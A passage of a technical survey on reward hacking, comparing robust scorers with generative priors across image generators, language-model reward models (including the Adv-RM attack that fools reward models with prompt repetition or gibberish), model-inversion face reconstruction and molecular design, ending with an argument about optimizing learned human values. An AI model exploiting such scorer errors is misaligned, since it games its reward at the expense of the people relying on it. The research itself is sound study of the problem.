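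An ablation on a second set of prompts tested the two perturbations separately. With DRaFT, AlignProp and ReFL, either one improved all three scores, and using both worked best. Perturbing the weights raised the HPSv2 score more than perturbing the picture did, so picture perturbation, the part of the method most like a robust scorer, was not the main source of the gain. With DRTune, either perturbation alone lowered the PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, and only the combination improved every score. The size of the ImageReward improvement is uncertain because the paper reports the resulting score as 0.903 in one place and 1.452 in another.

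The method also improved all three scores on larger generators, though sometimes only slightly. On Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune alone lowered the PickScore from 22.40 to 22.33 on the second set of prompts, and adding flattening raised it to 22.41. Flattening reduced the FID between the original model's pictures and the fine-tuned model's from 76.4 to 48.7 with ReFL, but increased it from 88.8 to 92.9 with DRTune, so it doesn't work simply by keeping the generator close to where it started.

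Nearly all of this evidence consists of scores from other reward models. PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned CLIP models, so they may share weaknesses, and an image that exploits one model could also score well on the other. Kim and Sim acknowledge that such scores are imperfect substitutes for human judgement. They also ran a study with 17 people, which they describe as supporting evidence but too small for firm conclusions.

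### Robust image-text scorers

HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned CLIP models, so attempts to make CLIP robust offer one way to judge whether a robust preference model is practical. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) fine-tuned CLIP adversarially for a short time on eight GPUs. CLIP converts a picture and a text into two lists of numbers and scores their match by the cosine of the angle between them. Ganz and Elad searched for a small change to each picture that lowered its match with its caption, then adjusted the image encoder to raise the match again. They kept the text encoder fixed, which saved compute and made training more stable.

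The changes had an L2 size of at most 1.5, the same as the invisible one-level change that fooled the linear scorer and much smaller than is usual in robustness research. Ganz and Elad wanted recognizable gradients rather than high robust accuracy, and they worried that stronger attacks would damage what CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned images.

The ordinary CLIP model's gradients were meaningless and blocky. Randomized smoothing improved them somewhat, and adversarial fine-tuning improved them more. Ganz and Elad judged this by eye, and also tested the gradients in CLIPDraw, a program that draws a picture by adjusting a set of curves until CLIP scores it as a good match for a text. They made 100 drawings with each model, and an automatic aesthetics predictor rated the robust model's drawing higher 78% of the time. A separate, larger CLIP model matched 1% of the ordinary model's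 drawings to the right text out of all 100, compared with 32% of the robust model's.

CLIPDraw normally scores many randomly altered copies of the drawing, which smooths the gradient. With this step on, the larger CLIP model matched 70% of the ordinary model's drawings and 72% of the robust model's to the right text. The difference was still clear with a different CLIP model, at 31% against 52%, and the aesthetics predictor scored the robust model's drawings higher 66% of the time. Averaging over altered copies therefore provides much of the benefit of robustness, but perhaps not all of it.

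Ganz and Elad also generated pictures from captions by changing pixels directly, without a generator. They started from a low-resolution picture drawn from a simple statistical model of images and followed the robust model's gradient, again averaging over altered copies. The results matched their captions better than those of several large generators, according to a CLIP-based score, but their FID was worse, at 42.3 compared with 12.2 for GLIDE. Santurkar and colleagues had found the same pattern with a robust ImageNet classifier, which did well on a measure close to the search's objective and badly on FID.

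*Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) says CLIPAG's pictures are often unrealistic and depend heavily on the altered copies. The paper adds an energy-based loss to the adversarial loss, much as earlier work trained a single network as both a classifier and a density model.

Robust CLIP models could also help with evaluation, as perceptual metrics. Like LPIPS, these metrics estimate how similar two pictures look to people. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that features from adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models outperform existing metrics not trained on similarity judgements. In one test of detecting explicit images, a small change to a picture made a standard metric fail completely, while the robust metric stayed accurate. Searching for pictures with matching features can also show which pictures the metric rates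 as similar.

These results make a robust preference model look more feasible than Kim and Sim suggest. One could fine-tune a robust CLIP model on human preferences, though this might undo some of its robustness. Neither CLIPAG nor Kim and Sim tested such a model, so their results don't show whether it would reduce reward hacking.

### Reward hacking without gradients

If sharp gradients were the only cause of reward hacking, a method that never used the reward's gradient would avoid it. Reinforcement learning can train a generator this way, using only the reward model's scores. The generator makes several pictures for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

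In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with this kind of method and still found reward hacking. The human preference score (HPS) led to oversaturated colours, while a reward based on an object detector led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the centre. Under every reward, the generator produced structural errors such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

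To find out why the rewards didn't prevent these errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had a visible error. HPS gave the picture without the error the higher score in 53% of the pairs, hardly better than chance. With ties counted as half, the eight existing rewards ranged from 39% to 68%, with ImageReward the highest.

This failure differs from the one behind adversarial examples. An extra arm is obvious to people but barely changes the HPS score, so adversarial training, which makes a scorer less sensitive, would not help. The metamers of Feather and colleagues point to the same limit, since even robust networks recognized pictures that people couldn't.

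Hong and colleagues tried two repairs. The simpler one is an ensemble, which adds several rewards together in the hope that they have different weaknesses. The other is ArtifactReward, an extra reward for pictures without visible errors. It asks an existing vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and returns

p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

They left that model's weights unchanged and used about 200 labelled pictures to automatically improve the wording of the question. ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the diagnostic pairs, though it was designed specifically for this task.

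GPT-4o then graded pictures from the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on how well they matched the prompt and how realistic and attractive they were.

| Rewards used in training | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
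| All three | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic than those from the untrained generator. Adding the object detector raised realism slightly above the untrained generator's level. ArtifactReward raised it further but reduced some of the gain in aesthetics, partly because it discouraged oversaturated colours. ArtifactReward is also a fixed, learned scorer, so a generator trained against it for long enough may produce errors that it doesn't detect.

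Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, dealt with reward hacking by retraining the reward model while the generator learned. They used PickScore as the reward and collected reference pictures from another text-to-image model. They took it as a sign of hacking whenever the generator's pictures scored higher on average than the reference pictures, and then trained the reward model to score the reference pictures higher.

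They call the method adversarial in the sense that a GAN is. It corrects the reward on whatever pictures the generator currently makes, however far they are from the training data, rather than looking for small changes to a picture within a set radius. Density training does something similar when it lowers the probability of the model's own samples.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Stable Diffusion 3's PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82, and a version with a retrained reward reached 22.78. Although these scores were nearly the same, twelve expert evaluators who compared pictures for 100 prompts preferred the image quality of the version with the retrained reward 70% of the time. The usual remedy, a penalty for moving away from the original model, held the PickScore down to 21.84.

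The retrained reward was still biased. The generator trained with it beat the original Stable Diffusion 3 on aesthetics but lost on image quality, so the 70% came from a comparison with a generator that had deteriorated even more. Mao and colleagues got better results when they replaced PickScore with a small classifier that they trained to tell reference pictures from generated ones, using features from DINO, a general-purpose image network. Evaluators preferred the generator trained with this classifier to the original on all three measures, and chose it 72.4% of the time for aesthetics.

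### Reward models for text

A language model's reward model scores a written answer to a prompt. The answer is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary), and the network turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. One can compute the reward's gradient with respect to an embedding, but a small step along it usually leads to a list of numbers that matches no token. Getting back to readable text requires a jump to another token, and the gradient poorly predicts how the reward changes over such distances. So text has no direct counterpart to a picture that gradually acquires fox ears, and people can't judge whether a gradient makes sense by looking at it.

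A small change to a text is also hard to define. Adding the word "not" changes one token and can reverse the meaning, while a paraphrase can change every token and preserve it. A threat model based on distance would get both cases wrong. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds that people judge reward models by how they rank pairs of answers, so an attack has to produce a misranked pair rather than a misclassified input.

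Their method, Adv-RM, trains a second language model to write answers that fool the reward model. Let R₁ be the reward model under attack, R₂ another reward model, and T the average score that R₁ gives to an ordinary model's answers to the same prompt. The attacker's own reward is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise,

where C is a constant that makes the second case always worse than the first, and λ is usually greater than 1. The attacker therefore looks for answers that R₁ rates above average and R₂ rates very low. Bukharin and colleagues treat this disagreement as a sign that the answer is bad.

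In a test that used a third reward model in place of human judgement, disagreement was a good sign of poor quality only when it was large. Its correlation with quality was −0.70 for the attacker's answers but −0.05 for ordinary ones. This suggests why penalizing disagreement within an ensemble is a weak defence, since for most answers the penalty is almost uncorrelated with quality.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and showed the resulting pairs to four people, who judged 50 pairs for each attack method without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the share of attacks they judged successful. Of the other two attacks, one replaces words with synonyms and the other trains a language model on the reward for too long.

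| Reward model | Synonyms | Overlong training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Each reward model had its own weakness. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron's model favored long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model favored answers without punctuation. These flaws are obvious to a reader, unlike an image classifier's speckle.

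To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1000 of the attacker's answers with ordinary answers to the same prompts, labelled the ordinary answers as better, and retrained the model from scratch on these pairs and the original data. They then trained a new attacker against the new reward model and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an unrepaired one. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was the later decline in quality. The repaired model was also no less accurate on a standard test of reward models, scoring 84.0% compared with 83.3% for the unrepaired one.

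The whole process took 672 GPU hours, three times as many as ordinary training. Adding well over 1000 attack pairs made the resulting language models worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect this was because the attacks were too similar to one another.

The failure of the attack after two rounds is also limited evidence of robustness, because training used the same kind of attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's image classifier looked robust until other researchers searched for adversarial examples in a different way. Adv-RM can't find answers that both reward models wrongly rate highly, and *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) points out that Adv-RM's attacker writes only natural-language responses, so it doesn't explore other token sequences. The longer period of useful training is better evidence, because it tested the reward model against ordinary optimization of the reward rather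 than against the attacker.

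## Can a robust scorer replace a generative prior?

A classifier's score for "fox" is high when an input fits "fox" much better than the other classes, even if it fits none of them well. A generative prior measures how plausible the input itself is. An example with exact formulas shows how far either one can substitute for the other.

### A perfect classifier without a maximum

Let each input be a single number x from one of two equally common classes. The numbers in class A follow N(1, 1), a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those in class B follow N(−1, 1). A perfect classifier, which computes its answer from the true densities, gives A the log-odds

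log N(x; 1, 1) − log N(x; −1, 1) = 2x.

This rises without limit as x grows. The log-probability of A also keeps rising, approaching but never reaching 0. Gradient ascent therefore carries x past 5, which only about one member of A in 30,000 exceeds, and then past 10, which practically no member of either class exceeds. The classifier is still correct to favour A at 10, because 10 is far more probable under A than under B.

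Robust training doesn't give the log-odds a maximum. If an attacker may shift x by up to 0.5, the linear classifier with the lowest adversarial loss has log-odds of x instead of 2x. They increase half as fast, but still without limit.

Adding the prior does supply one. With guidance scale s, the search now maximizes

log p(x) + s log p(A|x).

At s = 1 this is the log-density of A plus a constant, so the best input is x = 1, the most typical member of the class. The best input rises only to about 1.65 at s = 10 and about 2.45 at s = 100, because the prior's penalty gets steeper as x moves away from the data, while the classifier's log-probability flattens out.

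So even a flawless scorer needs a prior if nothing else limits the search. A flawed scorer can still mislead the search when there is a prior. Suppose the scorer is a reward model, whose output has no ceiling, and it returns log p(A|x) plus an error of 0.5 in a narrow band around x = 3. At s = 1, the combined objective is 1.5 lower at 3 than at 1, so the error does no harm. At s = 10, the error is multiplied by ten and the objective is about 3.5 higher at 3 than at 1.65, so the search ends up in the band. About one member of A in 44 lies beyond 3, so an input there is unusual but plausible, and the prior hardly penalizes it.

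A robust scorer would remove this error. If the band is 0.02 wide and the scorer returns the lowest value within 0.1 of x, the extra 0.5 disappears. But if the scorer overrates everything above 2.5, taking the minimum over such a short distance changes almost nothing. Neither repair removes errors that are both broad and plausible. Hong and colleagues found that duplicated limbs barely lowered a reward model's score, which may be an error of this kind.

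### Where the two repairs overlap

A generative prior can also remove speckle, which is what robust training is usually for. Take the two-coordinate classifier with weights (1, 3), where the second coordinate is 0 in all real data. Let a generator produce only inputs of the form G(z) = (z, 0), and search over z. By the chain rule, the gradient for z is

J_Gᵀ ∇f = 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1,

where J_G holds the derivatives of the generator's output. The faulty weight of 3 drops out. A robust classifier with weights (1, 0) gives exactly the same gradient, so with this generator robustness brings no benefit at all.

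A prior can therefore make robustness unnecessary for errors off the data manifold, but robustness can't keep the search from moving out to x = 10. Real generators confine the search imperfectly, so robustness could still help. The experiments fall into four cases.

| | No generative prior | Generative prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scorer | Speckle, unless the search favours coarse structure | Plausible pictures, but strong optimization can still exploit the scorer |
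| Robust scorer | Recognizable features, often in an unnatural picture | Usually somewhat better than an ordinary scorer with the same prior |

The diffusion model that Kawar and colleagues used had a far better ImageNet FID without guidance than Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifier had on its own. The resolutions differed, but the prior clearly accounts for most of the image quality.

### Pictures from an ordinary scorer

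Direct Ascent Synthesis, the layered method that Fort and Whitaker used with ordinary CLIP models, looks like an exception, since it involves neither robust training nor a generator. They write the picture as

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) ),

where P_r is a layer of r × r pixels, enlarged to the full 224 × 224, and the tanh function keeps the result between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the layers at once.

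The layers don't rule out any picture, because the finest one can hold anything, including speckle. Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of why the method works, but the arithmetic of a gradient step partly explains it. Suppose that enlarging a layer simply copies each value across its block. The value in the 1 × 1 layer then receives the sum of the gradients at all 50,176 pixels, and any change to it is copied to every pixel. If every pixel's gradient is the same, the coarsest layer moves the picture 50,176 times as far as the finest layer does. If the gradients alternate in sign like a chessboard, they cancel and the coarsest layer contributes nothing. Broad shapes therefore grow much faster than speckle during the search, which runs for only 100 steps.

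At each step the method averages the gradient over 32 copies of the picture, each with added noise and a random shift of up to 56 pixels. In one comparison, altered copies and an ensemble of CLIP models produced some structure, but a coherent image appeared only after the researchers added the layers. The researchers used three CLIP models, though they report that one is enough. Some CLIP models were particularly poor generators, and the researchers could not find out why.

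The evidence for quality consists of example pictures and one statistic. In photographs, the power at spatial frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², and the generated pictures follow the same rule. This is a weak test, because random noise filtered to follow that rule would also pass, even though it looks like clouds.

Coarse structure also did not stop the search from exploiting the scorer. CLIP models tend to give a high score to a picture with the right words written in it, even when the letters are large, smooth and legible. To keep the search from writing captions, Fort and Whitaker subtracted from the score a multiple of the picture's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". They subtracted another for "multiple exposure" to discourage several images stacked on top of one another.

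In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to Gemma 3, a model that processes both text and images. They took the model's internal representation of a word, such as "Jupiter", and searched for a picture with a similar representation. They then asked a different model, GPT-5, to name what the picture showed.

With a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognized more than half the animals and 70% of the seasons in pictures made from the model's first layer, though with only four seasons, a blind guess would often be right. Without the hint, only animals were reliably recognizable. Wybitul and colleagues were studying when text and image representations align, not trying to make good pictures, and they point out that a failure may come from the search instead of the representation. They also had to favour the centre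 of the image to get a single object there. Direct Ascent Synthesis works without a learned prior, but it relies on several hand-made assumptions about what pictures look like.

### The starting picture as a hidden prior

Robust classifiers used alone also get this kind of help. For example, Santurkar and colleagues start from blurry, class-specific pictures. Jiang and colleagues show how much the starting pictures can matter. They generated CIFAR-10 pictures with a robust classifier trained by Mirza and colleagues and got an FID of 177.92. Mirza and colleagues had reported 30.74 for the same method with starting pictures built from the principal components of the data.

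The two figures come from different papers, so other settings may also have differed. Still, a nearly sixfold change is hard to explain if the classifier alone determines the image. Anyone who claims that a robust scorer has replaced a prior should report what the search started from, because a good starting point can contain most of the information a prior would provide.

### Limiting the output and leaving the reward alone

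The opposite strategy keeps the ordinary scorer and relies on the prior. A diffusion model always produces the same picture from the same random numbers. Noise optimization adjusts these numbers using the gradient of a reward, while the model's weights stay fixed. Every picture still comes from the diffusion model, but this doesn't prevent reward hacking. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows the earlier method DNO (Direct Noise Optimization) raising an aesthetics score on the prompt "fly" until the picture no longer contained a fly.

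DNO already penalizes improbable noise. Zhai and colleagues argue that this restricts the wrong thing, because a small change to the noise can change the picture a lot. They prove the point with a toy process in which each step multiplies the current value by θ and adds fresh noise of standard deviation σ. After many steps, two starting values a distance d apart lead to output distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence is about

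(θ² − 1) d² / (2σ²).

With θ = 10, σ = 1 and d = 1, the divergence is 49.5, about the same as between two equally wide Gaussians whose means are ten standard deviations apart.

MIRA therefore penalizes the divergence between the pictures that the adjusted noise produces and those that the original noise produces. Nobody can compute this divergence for a real diffusion model, so the method uses

β Σ_t σ_t² ( ‖s(x_t|z₀)‖² − ‖s(x_t|z)‖² ),

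where z₀ is the original noise, z is the adjusted noise, s is the data score and β sets the strength. This is a rough substitute. A true divergence is never negative, whereas this sum can be, and anything that lengthens the data score lowers the penalty. Zhai and colleagues leave its accuracy to future work. They did check the results with CMMD, a separate measure of distance between sets of images, and found that DNO's pictures had drifted 0.281 from the original model's, compared with 0.063 for MIRA's.

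The next table shows average rewards on 45 animal prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5. "Best of 50" means generating 50 pictures normally and keeping the one with the highest reward.

| Reward | Original model | DNO | MIRA | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics (learned) | 5.367 | 9.044 | 5.646 | 6.111 |
| PickScore (learned) | 20.390 | 25.568 | 21.161 | 21.365 |
| Brightness (formula) | −0.123 | 0.945 | 0.805 | 0.105 |
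| Darkness (formula) | 0.087 | 1.044 | 0.894 | 0.353 |

On the two formulas, MIRA kept 87% and 84% of DNO's gain. On the two learned rewards, it kept 8% and 15%, and choosing among 50 ordinary pictures did better. Most of DNO's gain on the learned rewards may have come from exploiting their errors, which the penalty blocked. A formula for brightness has no such errors, though it can still reward a blank white picture. But the penalty strengths differed between rewards, and the rewards have no common scale, so the comparison is only suggestive.

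People preferred MIRA's more restrained pictures. In a study with 100 volunteers, they won 80.3% of comparisons with DNO's when both methods optimized aesthetics. The share fell to 55.75% on SDXL, a larger generator, with HPSv2 as the reward. The paper also reports win rates judged by GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was instructed to avoid vibrant colours, extreme sharpening and entirely black or white pictures. DNO tends to produce those faults, so the human study is better evidence.

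MIRA shows that a prior can stop an ordinary scorer from ruining the picture. It doesn't make the scorer any more informative. When the constraint rejects nearly all of the reward's increase, there may be little useful optimization left. A robust reward model could in principle offer better directions within the same limits, but Zhai and colleagues did not try one. (Flattening the reward, as Kim and Sim did, is another partial repair that one could add.)

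### A robust measure inside a generator

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) combines robustness with a generative prior to make counterfactual images for ordinary classifiers. Its generator is StyleGAN, a GAN that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a realistic picture. The method uses a robust measure of how much a picture has changed and does not modify the classifier under study.

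The method runs as follows:

1. Find the latent code of the original picture and that of any real picture from the target class.
2. Connect them by a chain of latent codes z₀, …, z_T.
3. Adjust the intermediate codes so that the pictures along the chain change as smoothly as possible.
4. Release the far end, and adjust the whole chain while a growing weight on the classifier's loss keeps that end in the target class.
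5. Every so often, cut the chain at the point closest to the original that the classifier already assigns to the target class, and continue from there.

To measure smoothness, the researchers take a robust ResNet-50 and minimize

½ Σ_i Σ_k (w_k/δt) ‖h_k(G(z_{i+1})) − h_k(G(z_i))‖²,

where G is the generator, h_k gives the activations of the network's layer k, w_k adjusts for the layer's size and δt is 1/T. The resulting chain approximates a geodesic, the shortest path between two points on a curved surface, with lengths measured in robust features.

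In the paper's cleanest test of robustness, the researchers built chains from the same two pictures with the same generator and changed only the measure, trying four in total. Pixel distances gave incoherent blends halfway along, and features from an ordinary ResNet-50 left fading and abrupt jumps between classes. The robust ResNet-50 produced a smooth transition. The researchers judged these results by eye.

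The paper also compares the full method with four earlier ones on pictures of animals. All five search within StyleGAN2, so all have a generative prior. The table gives both the usual FID and a version computed from a robust network's features.

| Method | FID | FID on robust features | Classifier's answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE, which penalizes pixel distance | 18.5 | 50.1 | 98% |
| VSGD, which uses no distance | 23.5 | 46.7 | 92% |
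| RSGD, which follows a pixel-based geometry | 12.9 | 37.8 | 96% |
| RSGD-C, which uses an ordinary classifier's features | 12.7 | 28.3 | 94% |
| Robust geodesics | 8.3 | 9.1 | 95% |

All the methods nearly always changed the classifier's answer, but many of the earlier methods' pictures still looked like the original class. Some of these were adversarial examples that the generator could produce. They repeat the error at x = 3 in a form that a prior doesn't exclude, which is good evidence that a generator alone isn't always enough.

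It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from robustness. Only the new method starts from a real picture of the target class, which should by itself bring its results closer to real pictures. The robust FID also favours a method that optimizes robust features, even though Zaher and colleagues used separate networks to measure distances. The ordinary FID has the opposite bias, favouring methods that use ordinary scorers.

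### When the judge decides the ranking

The attacks in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reconstruct faces by searching StyleGAN2's latent codes for a face that the target network assigns to a given person. The search and the generator stay the same while the target network varies, so the study in effect compares different scorers with one prior.

The researchers graded the reconstructed faces in three ways. For the first two, they used separate Inception networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, to identify the person in the same saved pictures. The third grade is the distance to the person's real photographs in the features of FaceNet, a face-recognition network, where a lower distance means a closer resemblance.

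| Target network | Identified by ordinary judge | Identified by robust judge | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Adversarially trained | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarially trained, larger radius | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

The ordinary Inception network gives the best scores to reconstructions from the ordinary network, and the scores get steadily worse as robustness increases. The robust Inception network scores reconstructions from both robust networks as about twice as good as those from the ordinary one. FaceNet ranks the mildly robust network first and the more robust one last. The researchers don't treat either Inception network's scores as ground truth, because each may give better scores to images made with the kind of features it uses. Only people could settle which faces are recognizable.

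The study also tested one explanation for why robustness might help within a generator. The search can follow only the part of the gradient that lies along the generator's manifold, so a scorer whose gradients lie mostly along it should be easier to invert. The researchers measured this alignment in 48 networks and used it to predict how often the attack succeeded. On networks not used for fitting, the prediction had a pseudo-R² of 0.085, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. A prediction from clean accuracy and adversarial robustness reached between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on the attack and the judge. Robustness therefore predicts reconstruction well, but better alignment with the generator, at least as measured here, explains little of it.

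### Designing molecules and proteins

Offline design comes closest to a direct comparison between repairing the scorer and adding a prior. An engineer trains a scorer on a fixed collection of proteins, molecules or materials with measured properties, then uses it to search for a better design, with no new measurements until the end. The search tends to move toward designs unlike those in the collection, where the scorer is unreliable.

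Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, changed the scorer. While training it, they repeatedly run gradient ascent from known designs and minimize

E[ (f(x) − y)² ] + α ( E[f(x_found)] − E[f(x)] ).

The first term fits the measurements y. The second lowers the scores of designs the search has just found and raises those of the known designs. Adversarial training also uses inputs found by a search, but it keeps them within a small radius and trains the model to give the right label there. A conservative model has to lower its scores wherever its own optimizer would go. In the two-Gaussian example, this would bend the score downwards beyond the data and give it a maximum, as the prior did.

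*Conditioning by Adaptive Sampling for Robust Design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) keeps the scorer unchanged and uses a generative model. The method samples designs from the model and gives more weight to those that probably meet the target and are likely under the model before any refitting. It then refits the model to the weighted designs and repeats.

*Design-Bench* (2022) tested both methods on the same tasks, and neither was better on all of them. They performed about equally well at designing fluorescent proteins and DNA sequences. The conservative model did better on robot bodies, and adaptive sampling did somewhat better on superconducting materials. Plain gradient ascent on an ordinary scorer was competitive on several tasks, so it is unclear whether either repair was needed there.

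The tasks also differ in how much a prior could help. In one, the goal is to find eight letters of DNA that bind strongly to a protein. Every string of eight letters is a possible piece of DNA, so no proposal is implausible in the way that speckle is an implausible photograph. The benchmark has laboratory measurements for all these strings, so it can grade any proposal. For fluorescent proteins and superconductors, it relies on another learned model, which a search may also fool. The results show that a pessimistic scorer can compete with a generative prior in some design problems, but they don't show whether small-radius robustness would be enough, or whether combining the two approaches would work better than using either alone.

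### One network for both jobs

A single network can serve as both scorer and prior. Grathwohl and colleagues' joint energy-based model (JEM) uses a classifier's logits to define a joint density over images and labels. In the two-Gaussian example, a perfect joint model's logit for class A would be log N(x; 1, 1) plus a constant. Unlike the classifier's log-odds, this logit has a maximum at x = 1, so gradient ascent on it would stop among the data.

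JEM is not robust, however. Jiang and colleagues added adversarial training in a method called EB-JDAT. It maximizes

log p(y | x̃, x) + log p(x̃ | x) + log p(x),

where x is a real image and x̃ an attacked version of it. The first term trains the network to classify attacked images correctly. The last is density training, with samples that the network generates itself. For the middle term, the method searches near each real image for a version with the highest energy and then trains the network to bring its energy back down to the real image's.

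The table compares networks on CIFAR-10. JEM++ is a faster and more stable version of JEM.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
| JEM++ | 93.73% | 41.06% | 37.12 |
| Mirza and colleagues' robust classifier | 83.36% | 49.02% | 177.92 |
| EB-JDAT | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

EB-JDAT is the most robust network here and also has the best FID. The paper's introduction reports 68.76% under AutoAttack, but its results section gives that figure for a weaker attack. The researchers used standard AutoAttack, without adapting it to the new defence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier also did well on that test but did worse when Zhang and colleagues adapted their attacks to it, so it would be worth testing EB-JDAT with adapted attacks too.

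In an ablation of the version built on JEM++, the network reached 62.96% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with only the classification term, and 64.61% with the other two terms added. The best conventional adversarial training method in the paper's comparison reached 55.52% with the same architecture. Most of the advantage over conventional training therefore appeared without any density learning, and something else in the training set-up may be responsible.

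The generative gain is easier to trace. With the classification term alone, the FID was 173.53, though this run also collapsed at epoch 41. Adding the middle term lowered it to 42.57, and full density training lowered it slightly further, to 39.67. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the middle term, which compares real images with their high-energy neighbours. This supports the energy account of robust classifiers, in which real images come to lie in broad regions of low energy, but it also shows that training for the right label isn't enough to produce such regions.

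EB-JDAT is still a weak prior. Its FID of 27.42 is far worse than the 7.45 of the BigGAN that Ganz and Elad improved, or the 7.67 of the small diffusion model in Kawar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. Training one model for both generation and robust classification doesn't remove the conflict between them. Another joint model in the comparison, which had no adversarial training, reached an FID of 17.38 and a clean accuracy of 96.03%, but its accuracy under attack was only 29.63%.

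*Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025) uses adversarial training for both classification and generation. The network learns to label attacked images correctly. It also learns to tell real images from inputs, found with PGD, to which it wrongly gives a high density. This second part replaces the noisy and unstable sampling in JEM. The paper reports that a version tuned for generation produces better ImageNet images than BigGAN and comes close to diffusion models in quality. If other groups confirm it, this will be the best evidence that one adversarially trained network can do without a separate prior, although the network itself learns which images are plausible, as a prior does.

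### Substitute or complement?

The case for replacing a generative prior with a robust scorer is strongest when the search starts from something already plausible, such as a photograph or a generator's finished output, and stays close to it. Ganz and Elad found that a robust classifier can improve such images without any further prior. In offline design, a scorer trained to rate its own optimizer's proposals conservatively was competitive with generative methods. In fields with plenty of measurements but no good generator, a robust scorer may be the only fix available. If dual adversarial training holds up, a separate generator could become useful but unnecessary.

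The case for combining a robust scorer with a generative prior starts from the two-Gaussian example, which applies even to a scorer with no errors. Real robust scorers do make errors, and even the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues sampled accepted a great many inputs other than real photographs of a class. DNO and the earlier StyleGAN methods all had strong generators, but the search still exploited the scorer. A robust scorer and a strong generator each leave faults that the other can at least reduce.

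This second case seems stronger for scorers that only compare classes or rate quality. It weakens as training covers inputs further from the data, because a scorer that gives every implausible input a low score has a prior built in.

The comparisons so far each cover only some of the four combinations of classifier (ordinary or robust) and generative prior (present or absent), and none runs all four through the same search and has people rate the results. Kaur and colleagues compared ordinary and robust classifiers without a prior. Kawar and colleagues compared a noise-trained classifier and a robust one, both with a prior. Augustin and colleagues used a single robust classifier to compare direct ascent with diffusion.

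Such an experiment would train two reward models with the same architecture on the same human preferences, one of them adversarially. Each model would then guide two searches, one over pixels and one through a diffusion model with a penalty like MIRA's, from matched starting points and for increasing numbers of steps. People would rate the resulting images without knowing which method made them, because the inversion study shows how easily a network can skew the ranking.

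Suppose people accept 10% of the pictures made with neither the robust reward nor the prior, 40% with the reward alone and 60% with the prior alone. If using both raises acceptance to only 62%, they are mostly fixing the same faults, and a developer with a good generator could skip robust training, which takes a lot of compute. If using both raises it to 85%, they are fixing different faults. The results from long searches matter most, because a scorer that looks good after 50 steps may not after 5000.

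## What do these results say about optimizing learned human values?

One argument that advanced AI could be dangerous closely resembles the case of the speckled fox. Nobody can write down everything that people value, so developers would train a model to predict it from human judgements, then use that model to choose plans. The argument runs:

1. A learned model of human values contains errors.
2. Some system searches a wide range of plans for the one that the model scores highest.
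3. A search that strong finds plans for which the errors are large.
4. The chosen plan therefore scores highly and is worth little.

The image experiments bear most directly on step 3. Searches often found inputs that a learned scorer overrated, though Fort and Whitaker got coherent pictures from ordinary CLIP models by favouring coarse structure. The experiments don't show whether anyone will build the system in step 2, and step 4 needs an assumption about what kind of errors the model makes.

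### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each plan's score is its true value plus an error unrelated to that value. Someone then picks the plan with the highest score out of a million.

| Scorer's error | Root-mean-square error | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
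| Gaussian noise on every plan | 0.5 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| An extra 10 on one plan in 100,000 | 0.03 | 11.5 | 1.5 |

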